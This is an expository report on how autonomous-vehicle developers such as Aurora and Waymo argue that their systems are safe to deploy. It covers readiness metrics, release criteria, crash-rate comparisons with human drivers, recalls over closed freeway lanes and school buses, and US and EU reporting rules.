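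The last rule is sensible because a careful operator will sometimes take over when the truck would have managed, and counting every such case as a failure would give operators a reason to hesitate. But it also lets Aurora decide afterwards which takeovers count as failures. Suppose operators take over once on 30 loads out of 100. If analysts judge 20 of the takeovers unnecessary, 90 per cent of loads needed no support. If they judge only ten unnecessary, the figure is 80 per cent. The result also depends on the simulator's accuracy, because the analysts rely on it to work out what the truck and the surrounding traffic would have done had nobody intervened.

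The indicator rose from 97 per cent in the second quarter of 2023 to 99 per cent in the fourth, which left little room for visible improvement. Aurora then focused on the share of loads that scored 100 per cent. That share was 32 per cent at the start of 2023, 62 per cent at the end of the year, and 75 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. The company expected it to be about 90 per cent at launch. It did not expect the overall indicator ever to reach 100 per cent, because a truck with a flat tyre will always need a person to come out.

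The two versions give very different impressions of the same driving. In the last quarter of 2023, trucks covered 99 per cent of their miles without help, but 38 per cent of loads needed help at some point. If the loads were of similar length, those that needed help needed it for only about 3 per cent of the distance. For a customer with nobody in the cab, the share of loads needing help matters more, because a single stop is enough to interrupt a delivery.

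In the last quarter of 2024, 79 per cent of Aurora's loads were support-free. Excluding the first two weeks, when a software fault lowered the share, it was 88 per cent. If Aurora hauled loads at a steady rate, only about three in ten were support-free during those two weeks. Aurora published both figures, which is good practice because the higher one describes the repaired software, while the lower one includes the chance that a faulty version gets onto the road.

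Neither version measures safety directly. Aurora designed the indicator to penalise on-site support because that is the most expensive kind. A truck loses points for a blown tyre even if it pulls over perfectly, but not for passing too close to a broken-down car if nobody intervenes. Aurora also reported no safety-critical interventions in just over 100,000 miles on the route in 2023. By the basic formula for a clean record, this supports a rate of at most one such intervention per 33,000 miles with 95 per cent confidence. That figure relies on Aurora's own decisions about which interventions were critical.

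### A closed case and a partner's request

Aurora says it began driverless truck service in April 2025, while the trade press puts the start in May. A couple of weeks later, PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat.

In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), attributed the request to certain prototype parts in PACCAR's base vehicle. He was confident that the truck did not need anyone in the seat, citing a safety case with nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, but Aurora agreed to the request. An observer who had been riding in the back on some trips moved to the front, while the software remained responsible for all the driving, including pulling over if necessary. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora maintained there had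 been no safety or technical problem and that the observer could sit in any seat.

The request is evidence that a closed safety case had not satisfied the company that built the vehicle, not that the truck was dangerous. PACCAR could infer from the word "closed" that Aurora's assessors had accepted the evidence for every claim on their list, for a particular truck, route and set of conditions, but not that anyone outside Aurora had agreed the evidence was enough, or that the claims included PACCAR's own standard for prototype parts.

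In early 2024 Aurora said it planned a driverless launch on a platform approved by the truck manufacturer and suppliers. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that by the launch, Aurora itself had validated and approved the platform. The readiness measure could reach 100 per cent with or without the manufacturer's approval. If the case had included a claim that the manufacturer accepted driverless use of its vehicle, that claim would have stayed open even after 2.7 million tests.

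Aurora had aimed to run tens of driverless trucks by the end of 2025, but it had only ten in December. It then reduced the number to free capacity for validating new routes and to prepare for its next hardware, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By the end of June 2026, its software had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles. That is far too few to demonstrate a low death rate, so confidence in the trucks still depends mainly on the safety case.

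Aurora eventually got everyone out of the front seats by switching to a different truck. It bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and had the engineering company Roush fit them with redundant systems and Aurora's second-generation hardware. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) placed the launch, without a "partner-requested observer", in the second quarter of 2026. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reported that the trucks entered service on 22 July. An employee may ride in the back on some trips to help with breakdowns, but does not supervise the driving.

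Aurora closed a safety case for the new truck and hardware before this launch, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. That was the right approach, because evidence about one vehicle's brakes and steering does not automatically apply to another's. Six days after the launch, PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, told investors that the company still had no plans to take the driver out, according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that the two companies remain partners and are planning a later generation of trucks together.

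### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* starts from the definition of safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which it describes as current in both industry and regulation. A system that is safe by this definition can still cause harm, provided the residual risk is acceptable in a stated context. For Waymo, that context includes the vehicle, the operational design domain, the cities and the size of the deployment. The same software could therefore be ready for 50 cars in one city but not for 1,000 cars in five.

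The definition does not explain how to decide. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the criteria that Waymo uses before it approves a release. They fall into three rough groups:

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the design | System safety | Harm from faults, weak performance, incomplete specifications and foreseeable misuse |
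| | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how bad the result would be |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
| | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark |
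| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Handling of known problems | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
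| | Risk management | Missing or poorly covered requirements, and risks that remain after mitigation |
| | Field safety | New problems in service, and whether to suspend some or all of it |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, and others measure whether people have done their work. The system safety criterion, for example, includes the percentage of planned analyses that engineers have completed, much like Aurora's measure. Waymo also judges how mature the work is, based on how broad and deep the analyses are and how far reviewers can trust the checks. If engineers completed every analysis superficially, the completion percentage would be high but the maturity rating would be low.

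Collision avoidance testing compares a system with a reference driver. Waymo's reference driver is a model of an unimpaired person who always has their eyes on the conflict, which is a stricter standard than the average motorist. In each simulated scenario, the gap is positive if Waymo's system does better than the model, negative if it does worse, and neutral if they are even. The comparison covers whether a collision occurs and how likely it is to injure someone.

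Suppose a group contains 200 scenarios in which a car pulls out of a side road. If each scenario counts for one point, regardless of severity, a system that does better in 16, worse in 6 and equally well in the rest scores +10. Waymo sets a minimum score for each group and scores conflicts with vehicles separately from conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists, so a surplus in one cannot offset a shortfall in the other. Within a group, better results can still offset worse ones. If all six of the worse results happened at dusk, the system would pass despite that specific weakness. Reviewers therefore also need to look at individual events, and for vulnerable road users Waymo has them analyse clusters of events from all the criteria together.

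Risk management works more like the gap register. Engineers compare what the car was supposed to do with what it did, on the road or in simulation, and rate the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm. If a car sometimes misreads a road worker's hand signals, for example, the team might make it approach roadworks more slowly. If the remaining risk is above "very low", the problem becomes an escalated issue with a deadline. Waymo tracks the number of open issues and any delays, and the programme is in good standing only if somebody has reviewed and approved each issue and the deadlines are being met.

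Under Waymo's rule, an open issue need not block a release, whereas an open claim would have blocked Aurora's. Waymo's rule is more realistic about residual risk because it requires a decision on each known problem instead of a declaration that none remain, but it also leaves more room for leniency. Deadlines add another risk, since a team about to miss one can lower the issue's risk rating or close the issue early.

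### Approval with limits on mileage

Three tiers of people turn the criteria into a release decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the final decision and is accountable for it. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to choose a pass mark to suit the result.

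The board decides whether and how a release goes into service. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to the fleet in stages, cap total mileage, and allow fewer miles in cities where performance is less certain. Favarò and colleagues treat these limits as ways to control residual risk, which depends on exposure as well as on the car.

Suppose reviewers predict one serious collision per 5 million miles but cannot rule out a rate ten times as high. A fleet that drives 5 million miles in its first month would have one serious collision on average if the prediction is right, and ten if the true rate is ten times as high. Capping the first month's driving at 250,000 miles would lower those averages to 0.05 and 0.5.

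The cap limits total harm and gives Waymo time to react. It doesn't change the risk on each mile, so a pedestrian who steps in front of one of the permitted cars is no safer. As with any gradual release, a clean record over so few miles is weak evidence that the prediction was right. Waymo therefore has to watch for milder, more frequent events during the rollout, when it adds monitoring. Crash data can confirm or contradict the prediction only after much more driving.

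### Why Waymo gives no total

Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can currently add up risks from such different sources in a fully quantitative way. One criterion is measured in collisions per million miles, another by a rating of how feasible an attack is, and a third by a list of overdue issues. To combine them, Waymo would have to decide how many stranded cars are as bad as one unpatched vulnerability. Any composite score depends on weightings like this, and a published total can hide them.

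The committee and the board instead weigh the results together. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. This avoids false precision, but it makes the decision hard to predict or check. If a release narrowly missed two of twelve targets, an outsider who knew all the results still could not tell whether the board would approve it.

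In practice an outsider knows what is measured, but not the results or most of the targets. The paper leaves out its quantitative benchmarks on the ground that industry and regulators should agree on which metrics to use before they agree on minimum values. Waymo has published elsewhere how it sets targets for some individual methods. That order makes sense for writing a standard, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether a system has met its targets. For Aurora, the public has a score but little idea of how it was worked out.

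Favarò and colleagues also do not consider the criteria sufficient on their own, because the results depend on engineering and management processes that the paper does not cover. They expect the list to change, too. New criteria often begin as background information and count towards approval only after the company has gained experience with them. Engineers use a separate set of metrics, in what Waymo calls a hillclimbing report, to see whether each software change is improving performance. Reviewers receive these metrics only as background. This may protect against Goodhart's law, because the numbers that engineers try to improve from day to day do not formally decide the release, though Waymo does not present it as a defence of that kind.

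### Investors and auditors

Aurora reports its readiness measure to shareholders. In the letter that put the measure at 65 per cent, the company also announced that it had just raised $853 million. Urmson signs these letters and is also the executive accountable for the decision to launch. Reporting the measure to shareholders creates pressure to close claims, or to avoid adding them.

The published figures show no sign that Aurora gave in to the pressure. A company that wanted only to impress its investors would probably not have spent 15 months on the last 7 points and moved its launch date. But readers have to infer this from the company's behaviour, because they cannot check the number.

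The Morgan Stanley analyst Ravi Shanker, quoted by FreightWaves, found that by 2026 carriers, shippers and investors kept returning to a different benchmark, an empty cab with no observer. Anyone can verify that a cab is empty, which is an advantage over a weighted percentage. An empty cab shows that the operator was willing to run the truck without an observer, but it doesn't show why, and a safety case is supposed to supply those reasons.

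No official had to approve those reasons before Aurora's first launch. Aurora told shareholders in 2024 that it needed no further regulatory step in Texas once it had closed its own case. Critics object to how little the public can see. Before federal regulators exempted driverless trucks in 2026 from the rule on placing warning triangles, the Truck Safety Coalition complained in a public comment of a "scarcity of information", according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

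Both companies have since opened their safety cases to outside reviewers, though to different degrees. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had examined how it manages its safety case, from writing claims to identifying evidence, and had interviewed staff to check that they follow the policies. The auditors found that the programme met an industry best practice and an international standard for assurance cases. The audit covered Waymo's process, and the announcement does not report any check on whether Waymo's targets are strict enough or whether a particular release met them.

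Aurora's review went further into the case itself. Edge Case, a safety engineering company, spent three months on it in 2026 and concluded that it was well structured, in line with good practice and actively maintained. The reviewers examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of its claims, which they selected themselves. Aurora commissioned the work, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. The review came about a year after the first driverless launch, too late to inform the decision to launch.

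A sample can provide real assurance, but how much depends on its size. If reviewers picked 50 claims at random from 500 and found good evidence for all of them, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 27 of the 500 were badly supported. If all claims had equal weight, those 27 would be worth more than 5 percentage points, not far short of the 7 points Aurora gained in its last 15 months. Edge Case's announcement does not give the number of claims in its sample.

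## Does the record after release confirm the assurance given before it?

A safety case approved before release contains predictions about how the system will behave, and engineers can check them once the system is in service. They can use lagging indicators, which count past harm such as crashes and injuries, and leading indicators, which count events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses, broken traffic rules and assumptions that turn out to be false. A driverless car that passes between cones into a closed lane and hits nothing adds to the count of rule violations but not to the count of crashes.

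In November 2026 the two kinds of indicator gave opposite impressions of Waymo. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported the company's figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. It also reported California's decision to bar the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

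### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it also put many more cars on the road. The raw counts are therefore weak evidence about safety. A fair comparison of robotaxis with human drivers requires crashes per mile for both, and the two sets of records differ in several ways that Waymo tries to correct for.

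One difference between robotaxi and human crash rates is the unit. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company reports every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Using the 1.9 would make a robotaxi that crashes exactly as often as people do look about three-quarters worse.

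The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it allows a comparison between Waymo's cars and actual traffic. The attentive reference driver that Waymo uses before release can't be used here, because nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive.

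Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. The city average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70 per cent of its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8, because that is how often people would crash if they drove where the robotaxis do. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in the same way because the human mileage data are annual averages.

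The next correction is for crashes that are never reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32 per cent of crashes with injuries go unreported, so each reported crash represents about 1.47 actual crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. The 32 per cent is a national estimate that may not fit every city. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer on those measures than they are.

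Waymo also splits the crashes by severity and calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last two columns below are calculated from its published totals, assuming for simplicity that the human benchmark is exact.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | About 183 | 79–85% |
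| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | About 80 | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | About 3 | 85–99% |

The 95 per cent reduction is therefore based on about three crashes, where average drivers would have had 58. These numbers are enough to show a large reduction overall but not to compare cities. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes, but average drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles its cars covered there. Cars no safer than average drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15 per cent of the time.

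Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo doesn't report them separately because it has driven too few miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance at the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The Los Angeles Times described three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars and found that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any. That is reassuring about those crashes, but it can't establish a fatality rate.

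### What outsiders found

The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its researchers took the crash reports that robotaxi companies must file with NHTSA, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

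Jacobs reported in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, chance alone means the 68 per cent reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 76 per cent. IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the two used different methods and periods.

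The IIHS and Waymo results agree less city by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The San Francisco figures may differ partly because IIHS also counts minor crashes, which need not fall as fast as injury crashes. But Waymo's adjusted benchmark for San Francisco is also unusually high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles against 1.95 in Phoenix, so its result there depends heavily on the accuracy of that benchmark. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so other researchers can test the result.

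Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Low-speed crashes injure fewer people whoever is driving, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from where it drives.

Another criticism is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a transport campaigner, points out that Waymo drove nearly half of its 121 million miles in California over 18 months without a passenger. Waymo has a good answer, because its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by the same 82 per cent.

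Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined the causes of 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment, using Waymo's reports. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more somebody ran into it from another direction. This fits Waymo's breakdown, in which injury crashes at intersections are down 96 per cent but rear-end crashes are down only 48 per cent.

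When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in a lane with no shoulder. An SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison would omit this crash, because it covers surface streets and counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. The human benchmark follows the same contact rule, so the comparison is fair, but it could still miss much of the harm from a car that tends to stop in bad places.

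The total also mixes many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo replies that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research and that smaller groups would have too few crashes to analyse. Both are right, but pooling means the total changes very slowly when a new version is more or less safe. If the software that drove the latest 10 million miles had caused injury crashes at twice the usual rate, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82.1 to 81.5 per cent.

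### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo knew about its freeway problem by April 2026, according to the company's own chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). That month it recorded six events in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software in June. According to the filing, it began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Sataua reports that rides came back gradually from late July.

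The fix did not prevent further incidents. Waymo's cars were in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to get round Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The bar will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

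Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, the only remedy for the recall over closed freeway lanes was still to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall, over police officers directing traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall before filing it.

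Something similar had happened with school buses. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing stopped school buses since March 2026.

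None of this contradicts the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The comparison stops in June and leaves out freeways, and Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Including freeways might hardly change the figure. Suppose freeway construction zones account for one mile in 1,000, and the car's injury-crash rate is 20 times the human rate there but 82 per cent lower than the human rate everywhere else. Its overall rate would be 0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 20, or about 0.20 of the human rate. The overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 80 per cent, even though the car would be 20 times as dangerous as a human driver to road workers in those zones.

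The lack of collisions in the eleven incidents offers limited reassurance, because it is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24 per cent per incident. That figure assumes the incidents were independent, which they may not have been, since seven cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May.

The service record supports Waymo's predictions about injuries on city streets, but it undermines the claims that the cars recognise closed lanes and wait for school buses. It also casts doubt on Waymo's ability to tell when it has fixed such a fault.

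### Tying a measurement to a claim

A count of closed-lane entries is more useful to a developer if somebody has decided beforehand which claim it tests and how many entries are too many. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting of the standard, has argued that a breached indicator reveals a defect in the safety case even if nobody has been hurt and the crash rate is excellent, because the developer believed something false about the system.

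Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric with a threshold, measured over a stated exposure. An invented example for freeway closures might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car enters a closed lane at no more than one in 1,000 of the closures it meets |
| Metric | Number of closures entered |
| Exposure | Each fresh batch of 2,000 closures |
| Threshold | Five entries count as a breach |

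A car exactly at the limit would average two entries per batch and reach the threshold of five about 5 per cent of the time, so false alarms are fairly rare. A car at five times the limit would average ten entries and reach the threshold 97 per cent of the time. The indicator is less good at detecting a car at twice the limit, which would reach the threshold in only 37 per cent of batches. A larger batch would detect more of these cars but take longer to fill.

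The developer also has to choose a source for the count. A car that fails to notice a closure will not log it, so the developer needs an outside source, such as the road authority's records. If several cars enter the same closure on one night, the developer should count that as one failure and look into why they all failed.

If a batch contains seven entries, the claim about closures loses its support, and so does the claim above it, that the car is acceptably safe on freeways. The operator should take the cars off freeways while engineers find out what went wrong. The software may be at fault. The evidence may also have been unrepresentative, if the track tests used clean cones in daylight and most real closures happen at night. Or the case may have relied on the assumption that the authority announces every planned closure in advance, when some went unannounced. A separate indicator that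 counts unannounced closures could warn that this assumption is false while the cars are still handling every closure correctly.

After the repair, the team needs new evidence before it restores the claim. It could instead argue that the limit was stricter than safety required, but then it should show how the higher rate affects the risk. Raising the limit because the car failed to meet it would only hide the gap.

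### Letting measurements change the argument

A breached indicator shows that a claim is false. Dynamic assurance also reassesses the risk. Denney and Pai describe dynamic assurance as continued, justified confidence that a system is operating at a level of risk consistent with the approved level. They worry especially about practical drift, in which operators gradually loosen safeguards to improve performance, and nobody notices the safety margin shrinking because nothing bad happens. They compare this to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit.

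In the worked example, a camera-guided aircraft taxis along a wet runway at dusk. If the markings are hard to see, a safeguard is supposed to disengage the neural network that interprets the images. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests before release, or 75 per cent. The indicator allows two failures in ten taxi operations. In service, the operator lets the network stay engaged for longer to get more aircraft through, and the safeguard then fails four times in ten by the original definition of failure.

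The indicator is breached, so the analyst updates the risk without waiting for an aircraft to leave the runway. Adding the new results to the old gives 30 successes in 42, which lowers the safeguard's estimated reliability to 71 per cent. The same data raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5 to 6.7 per cent. With these changes, the modelled probability of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. That is about one and a half times the approved risk but still within the same broad risk category, so the change may be acceptable. When the operator also relaxes the permitted distance from the centreline and delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, above the acceptable level.

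The numbers are illustrative, and the indicator raises too many false alarms for real use. A safeguard that still worked exactly 75 per cent of the time would fail three or more times in 47 per cent of batches of ten, breaching the threshold each time. Engineers will soon start to ignore alarms that are false this often. The method also relies on a risk model that lists the relevant causes and safeguards, so it can reassess only the hazards already in that model.

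### Does somebody have to get hurt first?

Lagging indicators are ethically problematic because they provide no information until people have been harmed. Developers usually reply that a limited deployment bounds the exposure and therefore the harm. This reply is much stronger when they also monitor leading indicators. Suppose a new freeway system would cause one serious injury per million miles and enter a closed lane once every 10,000 miles. A 50,000-mile pilot would have about a 5 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone and a 99 per cent chance of entering a closed lane at least once, so the developer would very probably discover the fault before it hurt anybody.

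This works only if a more common and less harmful event precedes the harm, and if the pilot includes the conditions that cause the harm. For example, a pilot that avoids roadworks would provide no evidence of how the system handles closed lanes.

The bound also loosens as the fleet grows. Waymo's cars took several years to cover their first 50 million or so driverless miles, but from the start of 2025 to June 2026 they averaged about 12 million a month. A fault that injures one person per 10 million miles would have injured about five people in the earlier period. It would now injure more than one a month, and a software update can bring such a fault to the whole fleet within weeks unless the company releases the update in stages.

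San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, fears that stalled robotaxis could block ambulances and fire engines in an emergency. Hatlestad quotes his demand: "Prove it before you deploy it." Nobody can do that for deaths, because they are too rare, but a developer can test how its vehicles handle closed lanes and stopped school buses, either by staging them or by meeting them with a trained driver ready to take over. As with the campus shuttle's encounters at dusk in rain, about 3,000 representative lane closures without a vehicle entering one would support a limit of one entry per 1,000 closures. Waymo has a way to collect these encounters, since it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

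## What must developers report, and do the reports reveal gaps?

Waymo's closed-lane incidents are on public record partly because American law requires companies to explain their recalls. Before driverless cars entered service, people who wanted to follow a developer's progress relied mainly on California's disengagement reports. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test. Each year, companies with a testing permit sent the state their disengagement counts and test mileage, which the state published.

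### Why California stopped counting disengagements

Anyone could rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at the British transport laboratory TRL, explains that people relied too much on this figure because they had no other. It was easy to understand, and a low disengagement rate seemed to mean a safer car.

A company's disengagement rate depended heavily on where it drove. If software disengages once every 500 miles downtown and once every 10,000 miles on freeways, a company that does 90 per cent of its testing downtown will report about one disengagement per 550 miles. A company with identical software that does 90 per cent of its testing on freeways will report about one per 3,450 miles and appear about six times better.

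Companies also had discretion over what to count. The old rule defined a disengagement as a deactivation after the technology failed, or one where safe operation required the test driver to take over. If drivers took over 200 times in 100,000 miles and the company judged 150 of those takeovers precautionary, it could report one disengagement per 2,000 miles instead of one per 500. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new rules, describes the old requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies could therefore have counted differently in good faith.

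Counting disengagements had its worst effect on the test drivers. A driver can sometimes avoid adding to the count by waiting to see whether the car will cope, but waiting is dangerous. In 2018, Urmson's *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* warned developers not to minimise disengagements just because the figures were public. He thought that too few could mean a team was driving where it had little left to learn. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it explains why TRL wants safety metrics that nobody can manipulate and that don't encourage bad driving. Simpson would keep disengagements only as one of several signs that a car could not complete its trip.

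California approved replacement rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Instead of every disengagement, companies now report cases where a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The department says the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

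The new count should contain fewer trivial events, but it still depends on the company's judgement. Suppose a test car heads into a closed lane and a person has to take over. Every sensor and program worked as designed, but the designers never considered that arrangement of cones. Under the car industry's standards, this is a functional insufficiency, not a malfunction. On a narrow reading of California's definition, the company would not have to report the takeover, although this event would reveal more about an unknown gap than a broken sensor would.

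Other parts of the rules may make up for this. Applicants must describe their safety case, including the standards they used and how the evidence supports it, but they need not submit all the evidence. The department also collects operating data monthly or quarterly and can ask about specific incidents. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an apparent traffic violation have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. These notices are valuable because they can record mistakes that the car did not detect. Koopman, quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, doubted that a fine of a few hundred dollars means much to a big company, but saw some merit in the argument that keeping a tally of violations is enough to motivate it.

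### Crash reports in the United States

Crashes trigger federal reporting requirements. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes in which a vehicle's automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company must report within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deploys. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report most less serious crashes involving these systems monthly, including any likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can lead to penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

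The order defines involvement in a crash more broadly than Waymo's safety comparison does. A car is involved if its driving contributed, or allegedly contributed, to somebody else's collision. That definition probably covers the crash in which a pickup truck fell from US 101 after an SUV tried to get around a stopped Waymo. Companies also can't delay reporting until they have verified an event, because a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice of it.

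However, the order does not require a report if there was no crash, so it did not cover Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026, which caused no collisions. NHTSA can still investigate such events and obtain a recall, but then the public learns of the gap only after the agency or the company has decided that it is a defect.

NHTSA intends to publish almost everything on the form. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. These are the fields an outsider most needs to identify an assurance gap. Without them, a reader might learn that a car hit a cyclist, but not whether the developer had designed the car for those conditions, what the car did wrong, or whether the same software is still on the road. But NHTSA can reject a claim, and companies must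 mark the passages of the narrative that they want to withhold.

Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also mislabelled driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. NHTSA is working with them to correct these errors.

### Approval and yearly reports in Europe

In the EU, an authority must approve the system before vehicles go on sale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that work in a set area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. The manufacturer must declare its system free from unreasonable risk, meaning it adds no risk compared with manually driven vehicles in similar services and situations. The manufacturer must show this overall and for each safety-relevant scenario, so good results on empty roads cannot offset poor ones near cyclists.

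The approval authority spot-checks whether the manufacturer's safety argument is logical and whether its validation plans are strong enough. It also has the car tested on a track and in traffic, including with simulated faults. The manufacturer needs a separate certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to find, record and fix hazards. The authority issues the certificate after an audit, for up to three years, and can withdraw it. One of the required processes deals with "potential safety-relevant gaps" in vehicles already on the road.

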